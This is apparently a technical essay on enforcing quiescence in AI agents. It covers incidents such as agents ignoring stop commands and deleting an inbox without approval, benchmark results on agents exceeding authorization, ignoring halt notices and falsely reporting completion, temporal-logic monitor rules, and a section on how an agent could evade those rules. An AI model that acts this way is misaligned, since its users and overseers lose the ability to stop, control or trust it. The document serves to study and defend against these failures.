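# Enforcing quiescence: how to make sure AI agents do nothing after their task ends

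## Why AI agents act after their task has ended

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, with an ordinary program running the model in a loop. It can edit files, run commands, send email or make payments for its user. Once its task is over, an agent should be quiescent, meaning that nothing belonging to the task can still change the outside world. The same should hold while the agent waits for its user to answer a question. Agents fail to reach this state for largely unrelated reasons, and telling those reasons apart takes some knowledge of an agent's parts.

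### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model can respond with a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, run a command. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the model responds with a plain message to the user and no tool call. Control then returns to the user. Everything from the user's message to that point is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

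The closing message may report finished work or ask the user a question, but the harness can't tell the difference because in both cases the model has stopped requesting tools. The message is only text, and nothing in the loop checks that the work is done or that anything the tools started has stopped. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) lists other ways a turn can end, including the user pressing Stop, a limit on steps or spending, a final failure and a safety stop. Joshi argues that every turn should end with exactly one recorded reason, because otherwise the history can show a turn that was cut short as "completed".

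An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of the work. Anthropic says the built-in subagents in Claude Code, its coding agent, inherit the parent conversation's permissions, with some tools removed.

A well-built harness records the message that started the turn, each tool call, each result, and the reason the turn ended, all as they happen. This time-ordered record is the trace. Suppose a trace shows a turn ending at 18:02 and an email going out under the same task at 18:03. A program that reads the trace can raise an alarm at 18:03, but by then the email has gone. The program will also miss any violation that the trace omits. To prevent the email, a component between the agent and the mail server has to detect that the task is over and block the message. Preventing all such violations requires a similar check on every path by which the agent can affect anything.

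### Four causes

An AI agent can act after its task ends because the model continues with work nobody requested, a process started by an earlier tool call is still running, a timer or message wakes the agent, or nobody told a subagent to stop. All four look to the user like an agent that won't stop, but a fix for one may not work for the others.

One clear example of a model continuing after being told to stop comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A user asked the agent to troubleshoot a Docker container (a program packaged to run in isolation), then told it several times to stop and pressed the stop and cancel buttons. According to a staff member in the support thread, *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, the agent wrote "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and immediately began checking for Python cache files, running one command after another.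 The staff member called this a critical bug. The user saw no repeat after updating from version 2.3.9 to 2.3.10, but a later post from a Linux machine on version 2.3.18 reads "It keeps happening…"

The thread doesn't explain how this happened. In a loop like the one in Codex, a message without a tool call ends the turn, so the later commands must have come about another way. The model may have included a tool call in the same reply as its farewell, or the harness may have sent it another request. In either case, the harness ran new commands that the model had issued.

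A better-known and messier case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes actions without needing a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). In February 2026 she asked it what it would archive or delete in her main inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes a screenshot in which she orders the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last time in capitals, while it keeps issuing commands. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She finally stopped it by killing all the processes on that machine, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety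 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue attributes the agent's behavior to compaction, in which the harness replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it nears the maximum length the model can take in. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the shorter version left out her instruction to wait. She had also deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

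The agent should have stopped at two points, first when it had suggestions to offer, because it was then waiting for approval, and again when it was told "Stop". Compaction explains the first failure but not obviously the second, since the stop messages were new. One possible explanation for the second is that the model received the messages late, because Joshi notes that a harness may hold a message typed during a turn until the next turn. It is unclear from Yue's posts whether that happened here.

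A process left over from a task can keep acting without the model. Once a tool call has started a command, the command runs until it finishes or something kills it, regardless of what the harness shows the user. Joshi found this in Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. A command with a three-second timeout was reported as timed out, but it kept running, completed its change and held the turn open for 45 seconds. A command interrupted by hand also kept running. This evidence comes from one builder testing one harness, though builders have little reason to invent faults in their own product.

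Users also report milder cases. *Cursor-agent (cursor cli) continues to run after exiting* describes a worker process that keeps running after the program that started it has exited. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reports that logging processes kept using a lot of processor time after the tests had passed, and that the Stop Task button had no visible effect. As far as these reports show, the processes only wasted computing power. A leftover process violates quiescence if it can still write data, send messages or make payments.

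Timers and messages can restart an agent that had stopped. Willison (2026) noted that Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep and runs it once the computer wakes. Krebs on Security quotes the security firm Snyk on engineers whose agents pick up error reports through webhooks (automatic messages from one web service to another) and propose code changes while the engineers are away from their desks. The agents in both cases are working as designed, and whoever set up the schedule presumably wanted it, but a job meant for Friday evening may run on Monday morning, when the reason for it has gone and nobody is watching. Joshi describes a worse case, marked as believed rather than tested, in which a crash marker survives a deliberate stop and the next restart resumes the work the user had stopped.

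There is less evidence for subagents. Anthropic's *agent view* documentation states that a dispatched session keeps running after the user closes the view, which is the intended behavior. The reported faults are mostly errors in tracking which agents are running. Artemonim, in *Subagents false complete*, reported that opening a running subagent in Cursor makes the parent chat list it as completed, and Cursor's staff reproduced the error. Another report, *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), describes instances that stayed alive when they should have ended. Staff suspected the way Cursor's terminal manages processes. Neither report describes any damage, but a user who sees "completed" has no reason to look for a subagent to stop, and the subagent keeps its permissions in the meantime.

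### Agents with no task at all

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed the task to examine how much of the problem comes from models' own tendency to keep busy. He ran six models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final text in one cycle became its input in the next. The prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agents had two kinds of tools, one for keeping notes between cycles and one for messaging the human operator, who replied briefly and only when asked.

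The agents acted in all 18 runs, and Szeider sorted their activity into three patterns. In seven runs, including every run of GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project. In one run, o3 started from ant colonies, devised a routing algorithm with "negative pheromones", wrote a Python simulation it could not run, and spent the last cycle finding four bugs by reading the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on its own thinking, for example by predicting its next action and getting it wrong. In the other seven, including all three Opus runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature. Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each of its three runs.

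This experiment is weak evidence about what agents do after a task ends, because no run began with a task. The agents also had little chance to stay quiet, since the harness called the model again as soon as it finished, and the prompt described the harness as built for "continuous exploration" and told the model to choose proactively what to explore. The agents had only notes and messages to work with, so they could not have deleted an inbox, for example. The models are also more than a year old. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a model will very likely find something to do if it receives another request, so whether an agent stays quiet depends largely on whether the harness sends one.

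### What the 19.2% figure measures

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark called AuthorizationBench and reported that agents went beyond the authority their users gave them in 19.2% of runs. Accounts such as SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) repeat this figure.

One study collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. Each task has an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of specific actions that lie outside it. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error but not post there. The agent is able to overstep in every task, but can always finish the job without doing so. A run counts as overstepping if the agent takes any listed action,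 harmful or not. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs, of which 1,315 overstepped. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort level and harness to 26.6% for the worst. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

Some of this overstepping surely happened after the task had ended. The researchers left each run open once the agent had met a completion criterion because overstepping may come afterwards. Two of the 14 kinds of pressure they built into the tasks are closely related to this problem: instructions that leave the stopping point unclear, and an expired instruction from an earlier exchange that still seems to apply. But they published no separate rate for actions after completion. In 106 of the runs with an overstep, the agent never completed the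 task. In the other 1,209, or 17.6% of all runs, the overstep could have come after completion, so the published figures allow a rate anywhere from zero to 17.6%.

Even those runs would mostly show an agent doing too much before its harness had declared the turn over, a slightly different failure from acting after control has returned to the user. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort hit the 35-step limit without finishing in 22% of its runs, in one case after reading a private finance file when the user had only asked it to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. Because every run had a five-minute deadline, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about timers or long chains of subagents. The 19.2% figure suggests that the first cause is common under pressure, but it is not an estimate of how often agents act after their task has ended. It is also not an estimate of everyday overstepping,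 because the tasks reproduce situations known to lead agents to overstep.

### Why an instruction does not settle it

When a task is over, can anything guarantee that nothing more happens on its behalf? The obvious approach is to write "when you have finished, stop and wait" into the agent's prompt, and a capable model should obey.

Such an instruction often works, but Yue wrote a very similar one and compaction removed it. Joshi recommends that the harness restore standing rules from their source after every compaction, so that they are always in the context. Even then, Joshi believes, though not from a test result, that a line in a prompt changes how likely a habit is but doesn't determine whether it happens. An instruction not to repeat closing messages left the repeats as frequent as before. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues found overstepping in 19.3%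 of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped less often than those that didn't (14.0% against 21.6%), though this is a correlation. Among the runs where the agent overstepped and contacted the user, 68% made contact only after the first overstep.

A prompt can do even less about the other three causes. A command already running on the machine continues regardless of the prompt, and a timer fires regardless of what the model last said it would do. A subagent has its own prompt, so it may never be told that the parent's task is over. After the deletions, OpenClaw's agent apologised to Yue and reported that it had saved a hard rule to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. That rule was another text instruction for a model to read, stored by the same system that had lost the previous one.

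## Writing the rule as a temporal property

A program can enforce a rule only if the rule refers to events that the program can observe. A quiescence rule needs three such events: an authorised start, an end, and an effect. The formula connecting them fits on one line, but the rule can fail if any of the events is poorly chosen.

### Who declares the end

In most agent software, the model's output determines when the task ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and found that in 13 of them, whether the agent continues after a model's reply depends on something the model generates. CAMEL looks for a set phrase in the model's text, and Hugging Face's smolagents waits for a call to a finishing tool. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK treat a reply without tool calls as the end. Three frameworks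 use ordinary code to decide. LlamaIndex Workflows, for instance, stops when a step of the program returns a stop event. The documentation of the last framework, CrewAI, did not make clear which approach it uses.

Wang and colleagues picked the 17 frameworks to cover the field, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate of the share among all agents. They also read the source code of five systems that ship in products, including Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands. All five check whether the reply contains a tool call.

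Models are not very good at reporting their progress. The same researchers used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and had the agent end each message with a tag for the current stage of the task. They compared these tags with the state of the simulated environment. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right stage in 87–89% of their messages after completion but in only 6–12% of those mid-task. Their mid-task errors were usually stages they had already passed. Leaving aside a formatting error in all its tags, GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time after completion, when it often still reported unfinished work. Some of this caution may be reasonable, since many of those errors came before the customer had said that the problem was solved.

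Agents' reports of completion also change when the state of the task stays the same. In a scripted test of nine model deployments, the researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%.

For quiescence, a missing end is worse than a premature one, because it leaves the agent free to act, whereas a premature end only means the user has to ask again. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) deals with premature ends. When the agent proposes to finish, a deterministic program checks its evidence against a contract for the task before letting it stop. Quiescence needs a simpler signal, because the user expects nothing more to happen once the harness has handed back control, whether or not the work is complete. The end signal should therefore record only the handover.

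On this reading, the harness writes an end signal whenever it closes a turn, whether the model replied without a tool call, the model called a finishing tool, the run reached a step limit, or the user pressed Stop. The limit and the user can end the turn without the model's agreement. OpenHands records any text-only reply as "finished", even though it has a separate status for a stuck agent. That label is misleading as a record of completed work, but it would work well as an end signal.

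If an agent keeps working after its task is complete, a rule tied to the closing of the turn will not catch it until the turn closes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "termination miss" and lists it among ten types of agent failure. Much of the overstepping in AuthorizationBench may be of this kind. Catching it earlier requires judging whether the task is complete, and automated judgements of agent runs are unreliable. The paper's system, which has a language model check the recorded steps against a list of failure conditions, located the step where things went wrong in 22–34% of the runs in one hand-built collection.

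### Finished, waiting, paused or cancelled

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, defines 14 states for a task. Five, including completed, cancelled and timed out, are terminal, which means the task may never leave them. Four situations matter for quiescence, and they differ in what may restart the agent.

| Situation | What closes the task to effects | What may reopen it |
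|---|---|---|
| Finished | A final reply or a finishing tool | Nothing; a new request starts a new task |
| Waiting for an answer | A reply that asks the user something | The user's answer |
| Paused for approval | The harness, before a sensitive action | The user's decision, within its terms |
| Cancelled or timed out | The user or a limit | Nothing; a new request starts a new task |

The harness doesn't need to detect whether the agent's closing message is a report of finished work or a question. Either way the turn closes, and the user's next message opens another. The distinction only affects which task the new message belongs to.

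Approval needs more care. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, spells out what people expect of an agent's stop controls in four clauses:

- Between a pause for approval and the decision, none of the run's gated effects executes.
- A rejected effect never executes.
- When a run resumes, each effect still executes at most once.
- After the caller has observed a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run lands.

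The pause applies to the whole run, so an agent that has asked for permission to make a payment may not send emails while it waits.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 production sessions of coding agents and reports that the median session spends only 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools. Most idle intervals last between one and ten minutes, and some last overnight. The rule would not apply for all of the other 80%, because part of that time is spent waiting for subagents while the turn is still open, but it would apply for long stretches when nobody may be watching.

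The rule also needs a single authoritative record of when the task ended, because different parts of a system can record different end times. In the platform described in *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), the web interface may show a task as running after the program that executed it has reported it complete, because the service is still waiting for the results file. Whether an effect in that interval breaks the rule depends on which record is used. Delivering the file may itself be an effect, so even an agent that behaves correctly may need a short time after the end to hand over its work.

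### What counts as an action

A tool call takes time, so the rule has to treat the call's effect as happening at a single moment. Khan uses the commit point, when the externally visible action happens and the tool can no longer revoke it on its own. For an email, this is when the message is handed over for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. Computation before the commit point does not count as an effect.

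Suppose an agent requests an email at 18:01, its turn ends at 18:02, and the mail server accepts the message at 18:03. This breaks a rule about commit points but not a rule about the timing of tool calls. It should count as a violation, because the email went out after the user had reason to think the agent had stopped.

By this standard, planning does not count as an action. *IdleSpec* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, has an agent plan while it waits for its tools. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the model reasoned. The model drafts possible next steps, some assuming that the tool will succeed and others that it will produce nothing useful. Drafting stops when the result arrives, and the drafts go into the next prompt as suggestions that the model may ignore. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised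 average accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks by 5.1 points, to 55.6%.

All of this happens inside a turn, when the agent is allowed to act anyway. A developer could run the same method while the agent waits for its user, and it would still change nothing outside the agent. *IdleSpec* also mentions methods in which a fast model executes likely tool calls before a slower model has verified them. Those calls count as actions under the rule if they commit, because a payment made before verification still transfers money. Ordinary model calls cost money and send text to the model's provider, but a spending limit and a privacy policy handle those concerns better than this rule does.

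Reads are harder to classify. Reading a local file changes nothing, although it may breach privacy, as with the private finance file in AuthorizationBench. A request to another machine may look like a read and still change something, for instance by marking an email as read or passing on data in a web address. It seems safest to count every outgoing request as an effect unless someone has established that the tool behind it changes nothing.

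Writing such declarations is laborious but possible. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) present a program that checks each tool call against a formal policy before the call runs. For one benchmark, they wrote contracts stating what each of 199 tools could read or change. A general shell command is hard to describe this way because it can do almost anything.

Memory writes should count if they outlast the task. A note that an agent saves for later sessions is a written file that can change what the agent does next week. Temporary working notes don't count, and neither does the harness's record-keeping, which has to continue after the task ends for the trace to be useful.

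### The formula

The rule can now be written in past-time linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators that look back along a trace. Let *a* mean that an effect commits, *e* that an end signal occurs, and *u* that an authorised start occurs, such as a new request or the answer to a question. The rule is:

G(a → (¬e S u))

In words, whenever an effect commits, there has been an authorised start and no end signal since. The symbols work as follows:

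- ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".
- S means "since". At a given point in the trace, φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at that point or an earlier one, and φ has been true at every point after that, up to and including the present.
- G means "globally", and requires the formula in its brackets to be true at every point.

A short trace shows the rule at work.

| Point | Event | ¬e S u | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
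| 1 | *u*: the user asks for a meeting room | true | respected |
| 2 | *a*: the booking goes through | true | respected |
| 3 | *e*: the turn ends | false | respected, as no effect commits |
| 4 | *a*: an email goes out | false | broken |
| 5 | *u*: the user asks for a summary | true | respected |
| 6 | *a*: the agent writes a file | true | respected |

The new request at point 5 makes later effects legitimate, but not the email at point 4. Because G applies to every point, that email makes the whole trace violate the rule, whatever happens afterward.

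*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, by Havelund and Roşu, distinguishes two versions of "since". The strong version, used here, requires that *u* happened. The weak version is also true if *u* never happened but φ has always been true, so it would permit an agent to act before anyone had asked it to do anything. The paper also defines an interval operator, [u, e), which is true from a start until the next end. Its example is a web server that has rebooted and has not been down since, which corresponds to an agent that has received a request and has not stopped since. The rule could equally be written G(a → [u, e)), with the strong version of the operator. The two forms differ only if a start and an end fall on the same point, which cannot happen in a trace with one event per point.

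This one formula covers two of Khan's clauses, if a pause or cancellation counts as an end and a decision counts as a start. The others need rules of their own. A rejection is a decision too, and once it has reopened the run, nothing in the formula stops the rejected effect from going ahead. Let *a(x)* mean that a particular effect *x* commits and *r(x)* that the user rejects it. With O for "once" (now or at some earlier point) and Y for "at the previous point", the missing rules are:

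G(a(x) → ¬O r(x))

G(a(x) → ¬Y O a(x))

The first keeps a rejected effect from ever committing, and the second keeps any effect from committing twice.

### One rule for each task

The summary file at point 6 was harmless, but the verdict would have been the same if a leftover process from the room booking had sent another email at that moment. The formula doesn't specify which task an effect belongs to. An agent with two tasks open has the reverse problem, because when one task ends, the other's legitimate effects count as violations.

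The remedy is to label each event with a task *k* and to apply the rule to each task separately:

G ∀k (a(k) → (¬e(k) S u(k)))

The symbol ∀ means "for every". A task's start now permits only that task's effects, and its end forbids only that task's effects. Rules of this type are familiar in runtime verification, which checks a running program against a formal rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that every irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that same object. LeanGuard can likewise restrict its temporal operators to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource. Replacing the object or resource with a task identity is a small change to the logic but a large one in practice, because every event needs a correct task label.

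A cancelled task needs one more rule, because no later message should restart it. If *c(k)* marks the cancellation of task *k*, then G(u(k) → ¬O c(k)) forbids starting *k* again after it is cancelled, though the user can always begin a new task.

The rule also depends on who can produce a start. In the system described in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent that has finished its work goes to sleep, and any incoming message can wake it, including one from another agent. This is convenient for asking a worker about something it has completed. But if each such message counted as *u*, two agents could keep each other authorised forever.

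A start should therefore count only if it comes from the user or operator, directly or through something they set up in advance, such as a schedule. The agent must not be able to forge it. LeanGuard is a good model for this. Its agent cannot write approval records. The customer's confirmation arrives through a separate trusted channel, and a claim in a tool's output that the customer has agreed does not count as confirmation.

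### A grace period, and how it leaks

An agent may have good reasons to commit an effect shortly after the end. It may still be delivering its results or saving a note to memory, and a request may already be on its way to a server. A grace period of *d* seconds allows for this. The obvious way to add it is to permit an effect if the task is open or if an end signal has occurred within the last *d* seconds:

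G(a → ((¬e S u) ∨ O≤d e))

Here ∨ means "or", O≤d e means that *e* occurred at most *d* seconds ago, and the task labels are left out for readability.

This version is flawed because each new end signal restarts the clock. Suppose *d* is ten seconds, a turn ends at 18:02:00, and another end signal follows every eight seconds. An email at 18:03:00 is then permitted, a full minute after the turn ended, because the latest signal came four seconds earlier. Models do repeat themselves in this way. In scripted tests by Wang and colleagues, most deployments reported their status again after the task was done, at points where the instructions called for no report, at rates of 90–100%. A user who pressed Stop again because the agent was still running would also extend its permission to run.

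The grace period should run only from the first end after a start. That event can be defined as an end signal that arrives while the task is still open:

f = e ∧ Y(¬e S u)

The symbol ∧ means "and". When the end signal repeats, the task was already closed at the previous point, so *f* is false and the clock keeps running. The repaired rule is:

G(a → ((¬e S u) ∨ O≤d f))

In the example, *f* is true only at 18:02:00, and any effect after 18:02:10 is a violation. The repair also fixes a smaller flaw in the naive version, in which a stray end signal would have authorised effects for a task that had never started.

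Cancellation deserves stricter treatment, because a user who presses Stop does not want ten more seconds of deletions. If *c* marks a cancellation, which is also an end signal, the rule becomes:

G(a → ((¬e S u) ∨ (O≤d f ∧ (¬c S u))))

The ten-second grace period now applies only if nobody has cancelled since the last start, so pressing Stop ends it early. Khan's cancellation clause applies from the moment the caller observes the stop, which is later than the click. The harness can use the time in between to shut things down, but it must not show "stopped" until they have stopped.

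The repaired rule needs only the operators "previously", "once" and "since", with time windows. LeanGuard's policy language has all three, and Sankar and colleagues proved that their program's verdicts match the operators' formal meaning. But LeanGuard checks a call before the tool runs, so a call it admits before the task ends can still commit long afterwards.

### Safety and liveness

Whether a monitor can ever catch a violation depends on the type of property. Alpern and Schneider gave the standard definitions of these types in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.

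Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every execution σ outside *P* has a point *i* after which nothing can repair the damage:

σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here ∃ means "there exists", σᵢ is the execution up to point *i*, and β is any possible continuation. An observer can recognise the violation at the moment it happens.

A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. *L* is a liveness property if every finite execution α has some continuation that satisfies it:

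∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ L

The good thing may still happen, no matter what has happened so far. Termination is a standard example, since a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow.

The quiescence rule is a safety property. If an execution breaks the rule, there is a first point at which an effect commits while ¬e S u is false. Whether ¬e S u is true there depends only on events up to that point, so no later event can change the verdict. The same argument works for the version with a grace period, provided that each event carries a reliable timestamp. It also applies to past-time rules in general, and Cohen and Peled's *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* accordingly uses past-time temporal logic to specify safety properties that a monitor can check on finite traces.

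"The agent eventually falls quiet" is a very different property, despite looking similar. Its formula is F G ¬a, where F means "at some point from now on", so it requires that after some moment no effect ever commits. If an agent sends one email an hour for a month after its task has ended, the trace doesn't refute the formula, because the agent may never send another. A month of silence doesn't confirm it either, because another email may follow. Termination can at least be confirmed once the program stops, but no finite trace can confirm or refute eventual quiet, so a vendor could promise it and never be caught breaking the promise.

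Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property. A single effect after the deadline permanently violates "quiet within *d* seconds of the end." Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explained that requiring something good to happen eventually is a classic liveness property, but requiring it within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, because time keeps moving. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, study a timed logic that is built for safety properties and can express responses within a time limit.

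A deadline can either forbid effects after a certain time or require an event before it. If an effect occurs too late, it appears in the trace as an event, which the monitor can check. But if the harness must confirm a stop within five seconds of the click, the violation is a missing event, and a monitor that runs only when an event arrives may never detect it. To catch this kind of violation, the trace needs regular clock ticks or the monitor needs its own timer.

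Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A user wants an agent to do nothing after its task ends, which is a safety property, and to reach that end eventually, which is a liveness property. Khan's four clauses cover only safety, so they don't guarantee that anyone will ever decide on a held effect. The formula in this section also covers only safety, and an agent can exploit that limit.

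### Ways round the rule

An agent that never reaches an end satisfies the rule perfectly. After the first start, ¬e S u stays true forever, and every effect is legitimate. Limits in the harness help, because they produce an end signal whatever the model does. OpenHands stops a run after 500 iterations by default, and Home Assistant allows ten rounds of tool calls. Such limits count the steps of the agent loop, though, so a process that acts without the model could run on without ever reaching one. A time limit on the start itself covers both cases:

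G(a → (¬e S≤T u))

The operator S≤T requires the start to lie within the last *T* seconds. Any effect after that time is a violation, even if no end signal came. This replaces the requirement that every task eventually end, which no monitor can check, with a checkable deadline. However, someone must renew permission for legitimate tasks that run longer than *T* seconds.

Splitting a task defeats the per-task rule in a different way. Just before its task ends, an agent could create a second task to carry on the same work. Effects under the new label would be legitimate if the agent's own request counted as a start. Even an honest subagent raises the question, because somebody has to be able to start it. The solution is to tie every task to the one that created it. Let A(k) contain task *k*, the task that created it, and so on up to the root grant, meaning the user's or operator's original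 authorisation. The rule then requires all of them to be open:

G ∀k (a(k) → ∀j ∈ A(k): (¬e(j) S u(j)))

The symbol ∈ means "in". An agent can no longer gain time by splitting its work into subtasks, because when the original task ends, every subtask beneath it ends too. A parent task can still continue after one of its subtasks ends.

The agent can also reopen its task by asking the user. If any "yes" to "Shall I continue?" counts as a new start, an agent that asks often enough can keep the task from staying closed for long, and the logic doesn't capture whether the user thought about the answer. The sensible defence is to make each approval narrow. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact proposal and to the state of the data at the time, and accepts it only once.

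Some effects carry no task label at all. A background process may change a file, or an email may leave from an account that the user and the agent share. The per-task formula says nothing about such effects, so an agent could escape it entirely by losing its labels. A further rule closes the gap:

G(a → ∃k a(k))

Every effect must belong to some task, and an effect without a label counts as a violation. LeanGuard similarly refuses a call if it cannot evaluate every relevant part of the policy. Such strict rules can also catch legitimate actions. In tests with simulated attacks, 13% of the calls that LeanGuard stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, and it would have to refuse the same tools in legitimate use. On a shared computer, the labelling rule would also flag the user's own emails and edits, since they carry no task label. Giving the agent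 its own accounts, credentials and working directory prevents most of this confusion, because any unlabelled effect that comes through them must belong to the agent.

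## Testing what agents do when told to stop

Anyone who controls an agent's harness can test the quiescence rule by stopping the agent partway through a task and recording what happens next. The outcome depends on whether the model stops on its own and, if it doesn't, whether the harness blocks it. These need separate tests because if the model makes no requests after the stop, the test doesn't show whether the harness would have blocked one.

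### Whether models obey

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents would stop when asked to but not forced to. Each agent connected to a server to report on the server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After its first or second command, the agent received a halt notice telling any AI agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. In half of the runs, the notice appeared at the end of the command's output, and in the other half it appeared as a message in the conversation.

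GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept working after the stop notice in all 40 runs, 20 per delivery method. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. The delivery method only affected whether they noticed the halt. Their final reports mentioned it in none of the 20 runs where it appeared in command output and in all 20 where it came as a message. In the message runs, the models typically finished the job and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop.

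In a follow-up with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (95% confidence interval 56–94%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini completed the whole check in all ten runs without a halt, so it wasn't just finishing early.

Obedience before a task doesn't predict obedience during it. In another experiment, when the agents connected to the server, they saw a notice banning AI agents. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs without trying a command, but Gemini did so in only 11.

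Attackers can hide instructions in a command's output, so some of this disobedience may be a sensible defence. That explanation is weaker when the halt notice is a message in the conversation. The task was also short, and a model that ran two more harmless commands may have been finishing up, although the notice told it not to. All three models are well behind the best current ones, so the exact rates matter less than how much they vary. An operator can't assume that a model will obey a halt, and needs to measure compliance again after every change of model.

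Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to the harness. A small program scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent loop as soon as it found one. On a mock task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs. Without it, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's. Munirathinam acknowledges that the design guarantees the perfect score, because a loop that has ended cannot call the model again. But the program acts only when a tool returns a result, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a command that is still running when the halt arrives.

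### Stopping a scripted model

A test of the harness should not depend on what the model chooses to do. The tester therefore replaces the model with a scripted provider, a program that answers the harness's requests with prepared replies. The script can request a tool at the moment most likely to expose a fault, and it can do so in every run.

Joshi's harness study includes such a test. The study divides harness design into 30 decisions, each with a card that lists the options, an invariant (a statement that should always hold), known ways to break it, and a test. The test on the stopping card holds the run in one of six phases and then stops it. For each phase, the table adds a simple way to hold the run there and a fault to look for.

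| Phase | How to hold the run there | What a faulty harness may do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | Pause the harness just before it contacts the model | Send the request anyway |
| Mid-reply | Send half a reply and keep the connection open | Run a tool call from the unfinished reply |
| Approval wait | Request an action that needs approval, and don't answer | Run the action if someone clicks Allow after the stop |
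| During a hook (a user's own script that the harness runs at set points) | Install a slow hook before a tool call | Start the tool when the hook finishes |
| Mid-tool | Request a command that waits and then writes a file | Report the command as stopped while it keeps running |
| Retry wait | Answer with an "overloaded" error | Treat the stop as another failure and try again |

The command in the mid-tool test should change something visible when it finishes. The tester should also run the same script without a stop to confirm that the change appears. Otherwise, its absence after a stop wouldn't show that the stop worked.

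After the stop, the tester watches for late effects, new model requests and live processes. Each test tool can log a line when it commits an effect, as Khan's do. The scripted provider can count requests, preferably by numbering them. A test that compares timestamps instead can mistake a request made in the same millisecond as the stop for a late one. The operating system can list the processes. When Joshi checked Crewroom one second after it exited, processes started by its tools were still alive in 15 of 88 runs. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted.

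Replacing the harness's timers with a fake clock can shorten the retry phase, so that ten minutes of waiting pass in milliseconds. A fake clock doesn't speed up real commands, so the mid-tool phase has to run in real time. The tests also need to be checked, which Joshi does by planting small mistakes in a copy of the harness and confirming that the tests detect them. A natural mistake to plant here would be removing the code that checks for a stop before each tool call.

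### How long to listen

A tester who has seen nothing for ten seconds after a stop has to decide whether to keep watching. Jan Tretmans's theory of input-output conformance, known as ioco, deals with this by treating silence as an observation in its own right, with the symbol δ. In ioco, a state is quiescent if the system cannot produce any output from it without new input. An implementation *i* conforms to a specification *s* if it never does anything, including staying silent, that the specification doesn't allow at that point:

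i ioco s ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Straces(s): out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

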